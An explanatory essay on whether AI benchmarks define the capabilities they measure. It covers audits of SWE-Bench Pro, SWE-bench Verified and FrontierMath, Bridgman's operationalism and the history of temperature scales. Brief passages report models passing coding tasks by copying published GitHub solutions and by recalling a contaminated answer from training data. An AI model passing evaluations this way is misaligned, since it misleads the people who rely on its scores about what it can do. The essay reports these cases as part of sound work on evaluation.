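# Do AI benchmarks and evaluations define the capabilities and dangers they measure?

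## What a benchmark consists of, and four ways it might define what it measures

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, programming, medical knowledge and refusal of harmful requests, among many other things. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Companies publish the scores when they announce new models and consult them before a release, and legislators have begun to refer to them. Each score attaches a number to a word such as "reasoning" or "coding ability". It is much less clear whether the number measures something that exists apart from the test, or whether the test defines the word.

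The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks that ask a model to make changes to real open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score shows at least that a model in a particular set-up wrote changes that passed the tests for about 587 tasks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls a quantity of this kind a criterion, because anyone can observe it directly. Coding ability is a construct, an attribute that people want a test to measure but cannot observe directly. In AI testing the construct is usually a capability, which is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. Some capabilities matter because they bear on a hazard, which the *International AI Safety Report*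 (2025) defines as any event or activity that could cause harm.

The 80% score is decent evidence that the model could handle other issues from the same software projects, but much weaker evidence that it could do a programmer's job.

Even the modest claim turned out to be doubtful. OpenAI audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete change could pass. Some instructions were misleading or left out requirements that the tests checked. These errors can raise or lower a score. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them, because only about 70% of the tasks were sound.

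*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks. The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained, though newer models account for some of the rise in scores. One of the old tasks asked for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. No system had passed, because the hidden test expected an entry named "Sample" and the systems reported "Sample.app". Once the instructions stated that ".app" should be removed, all five systems in the comparison passed, so the earlier failures came from missing information rather than a lack of skill.

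### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is usually described as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses this description. It omits the harness and aggregation, which matter a good deal when a system works through a task in many steps. The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory handling, and limits on time or cost. Aggregation is the arithmetic that turns many marks into one number. A score therefore depends on decisions about task selection, harness, scoring rule and aggregation.

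An invented test of ten items shows how much the result depends on each decision. Six items are small repairs to a program and four are new features. A model completes all six repairs and two of the features, so it scores 80%. Each row below changes one decision and keeps the model the same.

| Decision | What changes | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original test | 8 of 10 tasks | 80% |
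| Task selection | Four further features, of which the model builds two, replace four of the repairs | 6 of 10 tasks | 60% |
| Harness | The time limit rises from thirty minutes to two hours, and the model finishes a third feature | 9 of 10 tasks | 90% |
| Scoring rule | An experienced programmer must also accept the code, and turns down three of the eight solutions | 5 of 10 tasks | 50% |
| Aggregation | Tasks count by the hours a programmer would need: one for a repair, three for a feature | 12 of 18 hours | 67% |

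Weighting tasks by hours can also change how two models rank. Another model that makes four repairs and builds three features comes second on the plain count, with 70%, but first when tasks are weighted by hours, with 13 out of 18, or 72%.

Real benchmarks show the same effect, though not always as strongly. On all 642 tasks of the revised SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by two points, 96.9% to 94.9%. On a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, it leads 90.2% to 58.8%. Dan and colleagues built that subset from tasks on which at least two of five model families had failed, which partly explains the wide gap. Few benchmark makers sample tasks in a way that would support a claim about all tasks of a kind. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. They give the example of questions from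 a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

The evidence on the harness is more mixed. For GPT-4o, an older model, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists coding scores from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. Recent models' scores often vary less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that earlier comparisons had lacked: they ran the same model in the same harness a second time. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the model in the same harness. Yet some effects were too large to be explained by chance. One harness, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a competitor by 14 with another, so no standard correction for the harness can isolate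 the model's contribution to a score.

Network access is another of these conditions. When it was open, one model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The scoring rule in these benchmarks uses automatic tests to stand in for the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a forerunner of SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after an allowance for their own inconsistency. The allowance was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. METR does not conclude that the models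 are incapable of acceptable work, since each had one attempt and no feedback. The study also shows that aggregation can change a result. On the raw figures, the tests' pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. After METR divided by the human baseline, the gap was 24.2 points, although the reviews were the same.

### From a word to a number

All these decisions follow an earlier one about what the word is supposed to mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate the two using four levels adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, one explicit definition drawn from that set, which must specify what one would observe if the thing were present and how the observations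 add up. The third is the measurement instrument, the working procedure with its graders, guidelines, scoring rules and formulas. The fourth consists of the individual measurements.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and everything anyone might find demeaning. To systematize it, a researcher might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in a model's answer is then the number of times those patterns occur in it. Before anything is built, a person with no technical training can object, for instance, that the list leaves out slurs or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". After that, the researcher recruits annotators, writes their guidelines and collects the counts.

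Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the top level to the third. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give a general definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers to apply it. Each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and the score mixes their answers. People also read two mathematics benchmarks as measures of mathematical reasoning, though one starts from "problem-solving abilities" and the other from what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

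Bean and colleagues found a definition in 78.2% of the articles they reviewed, although they judged nearly half of those definitions contested. But Wallach and colleagues ask for more than a definition. StereoSet, for example, has a definition that does not tell a worker what to count. The 78.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of benchmarks that reach the second level.

The levels also help to sort out disagreements over coding scores. Dan and colleagues worked on the instrument, counting a task as valid only when its tests accept every solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all others. A benchmark could meet that standard and still leave open whether carrying out written instructions in an existing code base is what anyone means by coding ability. Some of METR's maintainers found bugs that the tests had missed, which is again a fault in the instrument.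 When maintainers rejected working code because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, the disagreement was one level higher, about whether "solving an issue" includes writing code that other people can work with. Fixing the grading software can't settle that disagreement.

### Four senses of "define"

The claim that a benchmark defines what it measures can mean at least four things, and the ten-item test helps distinguish them.

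The test may give the word its meaning. A team that uses "coding ability" to mean only the share of these ten tasks a model solves has defined the term in this sense. (The general view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it is called operationalism.) The test can define the term this way even if no developer has heard of it and no policy mentions it. It also doesn't have to be the only evidence, because a score on similar tasks might predict the result quite well.

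A test may instead be the only evidence available, as it is for an outsider who knows an unreleased model only by its 80% score. For this person "coding ability" keeps its ordinary meaning, so the score can mislead. A week of using the model might show that it is much worse, or better, than the score suggested. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels against which to check a measurement. This makes it harder than it looks for the outsider to check the score, although other tests and experience using the model still provide some evidence.

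A test can also change what developers build and what people mean by a word like "coding". Developers might train their next models on tasks like the ten in the test until buyers come to think of coding as mostly fixing small faults. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how benchmarks turn performance into an explicit target for optimization, and suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark measures that ability. A test can have these effects even when nobody is confused about meaning or short of evidence. Every developer could agree that programming is far more than ten tasks, have a thousand customer reports, and still train for the ten because competitors publish their scores.

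Lastly, a rule may make the result decisive. For example, a company might hold back any model that scores above 80% until outsiders have reviewed it. This policy could work even if the test were secret and nobody could train for it, plenty of other evidence were available, and everyone accepted that a model at 79% is hardly safer than one at 81%. The rule determines what happens next, not what "safe" means. Actual rules are often looser. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and an indicator can inform a decision without settling it.

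A benchmark may define what it measures in several of these ways at once, and may stop doing so in each way at a different time. For a year and a half, announcements of leading models routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then withdrew it because of contamination, meaning that models had been trained on material from the test. OpenAI stopped using the scores as evidence, but this could not undo any effect the benchmark had already had on models trained while its scores were widely reported. The announcement's title makes sense only if "coding capabilities" never meant the score.

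## The view that a concept is nothing more than its test

For a strict operationalist, "coding capabilities" can only mean a score. The best-known statement of operationalism came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before him. All the existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones, and until he had one he couldn't know what pressure he had reached. *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces Bridgman's interest in meaning partly to this work.

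Einstein's theory of relativity gave Bridgman another reason to define concepts by their tests. Isaac Newton had described an absolute time that flows evenly whatever else happens, but nobody could measure it. Einstein asked how an observer would establish that two distant events happen at the same moment, and found that whether they do depends on how the observer is moving. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that physicists would have been ready for this if they had always defined concepts by what people do to apply them. "We mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations," he wrote. On this view, it is a mistake even to say that absolute time does not exist, because the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless without a procedure for measuring it.

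### Length by rod and length by light

Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house, one lays a rod against the wall, marks where it ends, moves it along to the mark and counts how many times it fits. Even this takes care, since a rod expands when warm and sags when upright.

A surveyor measuring a large piece of land uses a tape for only one base line, then sights distant points from its two ends and calculates the other distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Astronomers measuring the distance to the moon use no tape at all and rely on sightings from opposite ends of the earth's diameter. For remote stars, they make rougher inferences from a star's brightness and the type of light it gives off.

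Very small lengths are a harder case. Physicists had calculated the diameter of an electron from the equations of electrodynamics, but nobody knew whether those equations held at such a small scale. Testing them there would require knowing lengths that could only be calculated from the equations themselves.

Bridgman concluded that measuring length with a rod and measuring it with light define different concepts, which strictly speaking should have different names. He called them "tactual" and "optical" length. He defended using one word for both only on the practical ground that, where people could use both methods, they had not yet found a difference in the numbers.

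### Intelligence as what the tests test

Psychology already had an even shorter formula. "Intelligence is what the tests test," wrote Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, in 1923. The US Army's psychologists had reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public was alarmed. A few months earlier the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, had objected that an intelligence test is nothing like a foot rule, because people have learned how to isolate length and not intelligence. (Five years later Bridgman would argue that even length was not one thing.)

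Taken alone, Boring's sentence is pure operationalism, but he is more careful in the rest of the article. He called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He would have preferred a technical term, since the ordinary word means so much more. He noted that people who repeat a test get about the same score, and that another test ranks them in roughly the same order. From this he inferred a "common factor", which every test mixes with some special ability such as arithmetic. He added that no test of pure intelligence exists, which would be false if intelligence were simply whatever a given test measured.

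In one passage, though, the definition does shield the test from criticism. Some competent army surgeons had scored low. Boring took this to mean that they had become competent relatively late, and he did not question the test. Anyone who used "intelligence" in its everyday sense could also have concluded that the test had misjudged the surgeons, but Boring's definition rules out that conclusion.

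### The argument

The case for operationalism fits into two premises and a conclusion:

1. The conditions for applying a quantity word exhaust its meaning.
2. The measuring procedure supplies those conditions.
3. So the procedure defines the quantity.

Bridgman supported the premise about meaning by observing that someone who can tell the length of "any and every object" knows all that a physicist needs to know about length. This is plausible, but it makes the premise about procedures harder to accept. A measuring rod works for houses but not for the moon, so no single procedure gives the length of every object. The conclusion follows only if the procedure supplies all the conditions for using the word.

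One complaint is that the view produces too many concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned in 1966 that it would endlessly multiply concepts of length and temperature, which would defeat the aim of a simple, unified account of nature. On this view, two versions of SWE-Bench Pro, each run in three harnesses with and without network access, would define twelve kinds of coding ability.

Bridgman had accepted this consequence long before Hempel complained of it. Chang explains that Bridgman thought physicists should start by assuming that different methods measure different things, and then have to demonstrate that they measure the same one. That seems a fair burden of proof, and a shared name such as "coding" doesn't meet it. But if a concept is nothing more than its test, nobody could call the repaired SWE-Bench Pro a better measure of coding ability than the original, because each version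 would measure its own concept perfectly.

Bridgman's book also offers a solution to this problem. Some things that nobody can observe directly, such as the stress inside a solid body, have effects that physicists can detect in several distinct ways, and he suggested that this is what people mean when they call such things real. If several procedures can give evidence of the same thing, none of them is its whole definition. This is close to the idea of construct validity that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed in 1955.

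Defining a concept by a procedure also leaves it undefined wherever the procedure has not been applied. Bridgman accepted this too. He held that a concept is strictly meaningless where no experiment has been done, and that anything people say about such cases is loose extrapolation. Suppose someone asks whether a model that repairs small faults could also carry out a month-long programming project, and no test of such projects exists. The question is clear enough, and people would build the test to answer it. On the strict view, the question would have no meaning until the test was ready, and then whichever test came first would give the right answer by definition.

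Still, Bridgman was right to warn that people extend a word to new cases without noticing. A score such as the 80% on SWE-Bench Pro makes this mistake easier to make.

### Bridgman's retreat and a milder reading

Bridgman himself soon gave up the strict version. In 1938 he admitted that the claim that meanings are synonymous with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein, and said he disliked the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. He said he wanted only to recommend the habit of analysing what people do. He allowed theorists to use concepts with no direct measuring procedure, such as the wave function of quantum mechanics, as long as some part of the theory connected to something measurable. By 1959 he found it incomprehensible that he had once hoped to analyse human thinking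 thoroughly enough to rule out unwelcome new ideas.

The psychologist Sigmund Koch (1993) blamed his own profession for the dogma, because psychologists had based their reading of Bridgman on a single slogan taken out of context. The charge is only partly fair. The paragraph containing the slogan adds that the operations for a mathematical concept are mental ones, which psychologists could easily overlook. But Bridgman also wrote there that the concept of length involves nothing more than the operations for determining it, so he meant what the slogan says.

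Chang accepts much of Bridgman's view but rejects the claim that a concept is nothing more than its test. Measuring is one of the things people do with a concept, so an operational definition fixes one part of its meaning. Even if the whole world agreed to define length by a standard metre, that definition would not come close to covering everything people mean by length. On Chang's account, a measuring method is valid if it fits with the rest of the concept's meaning.

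He also points out that many practical operations are not measurements. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood gauged the heat of kilns too hot for mercury thermometers by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. A chemist could later reject some of Wedgwood's figures because he knew how soon silver melts once it glows red. Programming has a similar background of practice, since people were running programs, finding faults in them and maintaining one another's code before anyone built a coding benchmark.

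On this reading, the premise about meaning can be kept if it is interpreted broadly. Bridgman wrote in 1938 that to know what a term means, he must know the conditions under which he would use it. The mistaken premise is that a measuring procedure supplies all of those conditions.

### What the auditors compared the benchmarks with

Operationalism has most trouble explaining how a test can be wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies observed in 1972 that if a method defines its concept, the method is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it is. On this view, an intelligence test could never underrate anybody, and a coding benchmark could never reject a correct solution. Yet in 2026 auditors found a large number of benchmark tasks that rejected correct solutions or had other serious faults.

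In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February, OpenAI examined 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI used an automatic filter to pick out suspicious tasks. AI agents then reviewed those tasks and passed their findings to a researcher for a final decision, and five human engineers also judged each task. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put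 the share with errors at 42%.

The percentages have different bases, so they are hard to compare directly.

| Benchmark | Problems under close review | Faulty problems | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | about 82 | about 16%, with 362 problems not audited |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
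| FrontierMath | the full set of 350 | 147: 135 corrected, 12 removed | 42% |

The 59.4% figure in particular is a poor guide to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason models fail.

The auditors needed a standard other than the benchmark for calling a test wrong, since every rejected solution had failed by the benchmark's own rules. Two of OpenAI's examples make that standard fairly clear. One problem asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that the diagrams include type hints, which are notes recording what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions, so a programmer who makes the tool work but picks another name fails before the tests examine any behaviour. Another problem comes from a change that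 fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The tests check for all three, though the problem describes only one.

In both cases the engineers compared the tests with the task as described. Anyone can run the diagram tool and see whether the type hints appear. OpenAI's reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro likewise read the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution, and formed a judgement before looking at the automatic analysis. In FrontierMath a model submits a short program that returns its answer. The standard is the correct answer to the question, which a mathematician can work out without seeing the answer key.

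An operationalist could reply that reading a problem and judging a solution are operations too, so the auditors merely replaced one procedure with another, and "flawed" means that the old procedure disagrees with the new one. Bridgman could have said this, since he counted mental and "paper-and-pencil" operations alongside physical ones. But in 1953 the physicist Henry Margenau, whom Chang quotes, objected that the doctrine is too restrictive if operations include only laboratory procedures, and trivial if they include symbolic and mental ones. If "operations" covers whatever competent engineers do to decide whether a program works, the claim that operations define coding ability no longer ties the ability to any particular test.

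Another weakness of the reply is that reviewers also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 review in which OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. If the experts' verdict had defined soundness, the engineers of 2026 could not have found the experts wrong. Epoch AI had also checked a random sample of FrontierMath problems earlier and found errors in about one in 20, far below the later 42%. OpenAI's two groups counted 200 and 249 broken tasks, and the company treated both counts as evidence for one estimate of about 30%, which makes sense only if the groups were trying to find out the same thing.

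The auditors distrusted some successes as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, could be solved only with a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly the release that introduced it, presumably from training data. OpenAI took this pass as a sign of contamination, though it would be as good as any other if coding ability meant only passing the tests.

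The audits therefore show that solving one of these tasks is not the same as passing its tests, but they don't establish that coding ability is a single thing that a better benchmark would measure. A person could accept every correction and still use "coding ability" to mean the share of listed tasks that a model solves correctly. This would be a more modest operationalism, though "correctly" depends on a standard that the test procedure does not supply.

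For code, that standard also rests partly on custom. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide which unstated requirements a programmer could reasonably infer, sometimes from the conventions of nearby code. The engineers' and agents' categories for what was wrong with a task overlapped in 74% of cases. There is less room to disagree about a wrong entry in a mathematical answer key, at least when the question is clear.

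### Where test and ability almost coincide

For some abilities, operationalism is nearly right. Under the rules of chess, checkmate is a win, so a program that delivers checkmate has won. Someone who runs 100 metres in ten seconds has shown that they can run that fast. There is still a little room for error. The timing equipment may be faulty, a chess player may receive moves from a hidden helper, and a sprinter who stumbles may be able to run faster than they did.

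In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), Lippmann imagined a committee of sports experts told to devise tests of athletic ability. The tests could take no more than an hour, had to suit large numbers of men at once, and were supposed to measure each man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. One of them could be a 100-metre race. The same race would be an excellent test of sprinting but a poor test of athletic ability, which also includes wrestling and golf.

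Mathematical proof is a close AI counterpart to the race. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a program can check every step, so a proof that passes proves the statement as written. Epoch AI uses this method for 68 mathematical problems, but notes that each Lean statement must correctly express the intended problem. It took 50 of the statements from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18, and it warns that some may contain errors. A model could then prove a faulty statement and leave the mathematicians' question unanswered.

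Any benchmark can measure its object as closely as the race does if its makers name that object narrowly enough. OpenAI could have kept reporting its SWE-bench Verified results as the share of problems on which a model passes the supplied tests. No audit of the tests could refute that figure, but it would be of little use in the deployment and safety decisions for which OpenAI consults its evaluations.

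## Quantities fixed by nature and quantities fixed by agreement

A reading from an early thermometer showed little more than how far the liquid had climbed in that particular tube. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every maker used his own scale, so nobody could say what a degree meant. By the 1850s physicists had a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular instrument or material. Credit scores have no comparable independent scale, and lenders manage well enough without one. An AI benchmark score might resemble an early thermometer reading, which was a crude measurement of something real, or a credit score, which exists only because people agreed on a way to calculate it.

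### Thermometers before temperature

People had words for hot and cold long before thermometers, but how warm something feels depends on more than its temperature. After a winter night outdoors, a block of metal feels colder than a block of wood at the same temperature. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the makers of the first thermometers, in the early 1600s, thought they were measuring felt warmth. That assumption caused no trouble as long as they compared similar things, such as two glasses of water or the breath of two patients.

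Then some thermometer readings contradicted people's senses. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels cooler in summer. Others found the same for the air in caves and cellars. In 1710 an experimenter used a bellows that had lain beside a thermometer for hours to blow air at it, and the reading did not change, though the same draught would have felt cool on a hand. According to Norsen, people arrived at the idea of temperature by puzzling over such results. Temperature was one of several things that make an object feel warm or cold, and the thermometer isolated it from the rest.

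In Hasok Chang's slightly different account of the same episode, people first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with their senses, and later used the readings to correct their senses. Norsen objects that the senses had made no mistake, since felt warmth also depends on things other than temperature. Both accounts are awkward for a strict operationalist, who would have to say that Sagredo discovered only that his tube behaved differently in July and January, although Sagredo reported a fact about the water.

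### Looking for fixed points

Before thermometer makers could compare their instruments, they needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's 2004 book about this history, lists more than twenty proposals. Otto von Guericke suggested the first night frost, Joachim Dalencé melting butter, Isaac Newton the heat of blood, and John Fowler the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. Nobody could check these proposals with a numbered thermometer, because the makers were still trying to establish the numbers. But they could check them with an unnumbered tube of liquid. If the liquid stands at the same height every time butter melts, butter's melting point is fixed as far as that tube can show.

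The temperature of boiling water turned out to vary much more than people had assumed. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that water warms by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. He suspected that dissolved air was making it bubble early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The purified water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac measured a boiling temperature of 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one, and in 1869 Georg Krebs heated water to 200°C without boiling it.

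Steam had a steadier temperature than boiling water. The Royal Society of London set up a committee in 1776 to recommend fixed points, and it specified a standard air pressure. Henry Cavendish advised hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of dipping it in the water. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that this worked. Even with the water above 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Around 1880 John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below its usual condensing point without turning to water, so the steam point had been stable partly because ordinary air happens to be dusty.

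People chose to use steam, and they chose the pressure and the vessel, but they could not choose whether steam would then give the same reading every time.

### Checking that mercury expands evenly

Two fixed points determine the ends of a scale but not the values between them. Suppose a maker fills one thermometer with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. He marks each at 0 in freezing water and at 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. NYU takes figures from Chang that show the three thermometers' readings in the same bath.

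| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water is easy to rule out as a thermometer liquid, because it shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so a warmer bath can give a lower reading. The choice between mercury and alcohol is harder. People observe the height of the liquid, *h*, and infer the temperature, *T*, from a law that links them, *T = f(h)*. To check that law, for instance that mercury rises by the same amount for each degree, they would have to measure the temperature separately, and for that they would need a thermometer whose law somebody had already checked.

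The same circularity appears well beyond thermometers. Tal (2013) gives the example of mass in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*. Physicists need a reliable way to measure mass to test a theory of it, but they need some theory of mass to judge whether a method is reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination.

De Luc tried to test thermometers without already trusting one, by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at freezing and boiling point should end up exactly halfway between the two, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer showed 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had surely given people mercury for making thermometers. However, his argument assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. John Dalton denied this in 1808, and his theory of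 heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc supposed, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer that all of them trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers in a way that needed almost no theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. If a body has only one temperature at a time and two thermometers of the same type give different readings, at least one reading must be wrong. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different pressures never differed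 by more than 0.3°C between 0°C and 340°C.

Agreement of this sort does not prove that a thermometer is right, since instruments of one design can share a fault. Regnault's test might also have failed to single out one type of thermometer, because several types might have passed it while disagreeing with one another, or all of them might have failed. Even gas thermometers did not always agree. One filled with sulphurous acid gas (now called sulphur dioxide) read nearly 3°C lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C.

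### A scale that depends on no material

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, accepted the air thermometer for practical work. But he objected that its scale still referred to one particular substance, and he called it an "arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

Thomson found a better basis for a temperature scale in the theory of engines. A steam engine takes heat from a hot boiler, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold condenser. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. Thomson therefore proposed a scale on which a perfect engine gets the same work from a given amount of heat for every degree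 between the boiler and the condenser.

Carnot had believed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a wheel. By 1854 Thomson had accepted James Joule's view that the engine converts some of the heat into work. NYU sets out his second definition, in which the ratio of the hot body's absolute temperature to the cold body's equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out, or *T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂*. If a perfect engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot body's temperature is four thirds of the cold body's. If the cold body is at 300 kelvin (27°C), the hot body is at 400 kelvin (127°C).

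The two definitions give different numbers. Where an air thermometer reads 200°, the 1848 scale gives about 180°, while the 1854 scale, counted from melting ice, agrees to within a fifth of a degree. Only the 1854 scale has a lowest point, which is zero. Both scales put all objects in the same order, and a formula converts one into the other. But temperature differences that are equal on one scale are generally unequal on the other, so thermodynamics alone did not determine which scale Thomson should use.

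The physicist Ernst Mach later argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. He was right that "evenly" involves a choice. But after Thomson's work, it was no longer a choice among fluids. Physicists also had a good reason to prefer the 1854 scale, because the laws of engines and gases take a simple form on it.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson approached the scale indirectly. They forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled. An ideal gas would not cool, and a thermometer filled with it would show absolute temperature exactly, so they could use the cooling of a real gas to correct the readings of a thermometer filled with that gas. At 300° the correction for air was about 0.4°. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), the modern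 preference for gas thermometers also comes from the theory of ideal gases, in which a gas's behaviour has a simple linear relation to absolute temperature. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier later put corrected temperatures back into the calculation to get better corrections.

Chang concludes from this history that the "real" values of an abstract concept such as absolute temperature come into being only when people successfully connect the concept with physical operations. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the history but rejects the conclusion, pointing to cases where methods with different assumptions give the same number.

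One of them is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated it from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron by watching drops of oil, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by his result. The jittering that Perrin relied on only interfered with Millikan's measurements. Other physicists got similar values from the glow of hot objects and the blue of the sky. All of these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as proof that it does, but none of them assumes a value for the number.

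Isaac has the stronger argument, at least for quantities that people can measure in such different ways. If the procedures created the values, it would be hard to explain why procedures with so little in common produced the same one. His claim is also modest, since it allows that a number can be stable while the theory around it is wrong, as Carnot's theory of heat was.

### Agreed units and agreed quantities

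Nobody disputes that some parts of measurement are conventional. Tal mentions the choices between metres and inches and between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which depend on consensus and not on facts about nature. These choices are harmless because any result in one unit can be converted to the other. A person who is taller than another in metres is also taller in inches, and in the same proportion.

On 15 October 1887 the International Committee on Weights and Measures voted to adopt the scale of the hydrogen thermometer as its standard. The resolution, which NIST, the American standards institute, has reprinted, specified the two fixed points and the pressure of the gas. The vote settled which instrument laboratories should copy, but how closely hydrogen follows Thomson's absolute scale did not depend on the vote, so another gas could have been a worse choice.

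Other votes and procedures create the quantity itself. One example is Rockwell hardness, which engineers use for metals. A machine rests a diamond cone on the metal under a light load, adds a heavy load, removes the heavy load and measures how much deeper the cone has gone. On the C scale, the hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 millimetres of extra depth, so 0.08 millimetres gives a hardness of 60. For softer metals, engineers use a ball instead of a cone, a lighter load and a different formula. Steel resisted denting before anyone built the machine, but the hardness of 60 depends on the cone, the loads and the formula.

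A poverty line depends even more obviously on a decision. The European Union's statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. If the median is €20,000, the line is €12,000, and a person with €11,000 is below it. If the statisticians used 50%, the line would be €10,000, and the same person would be above it on the same income.

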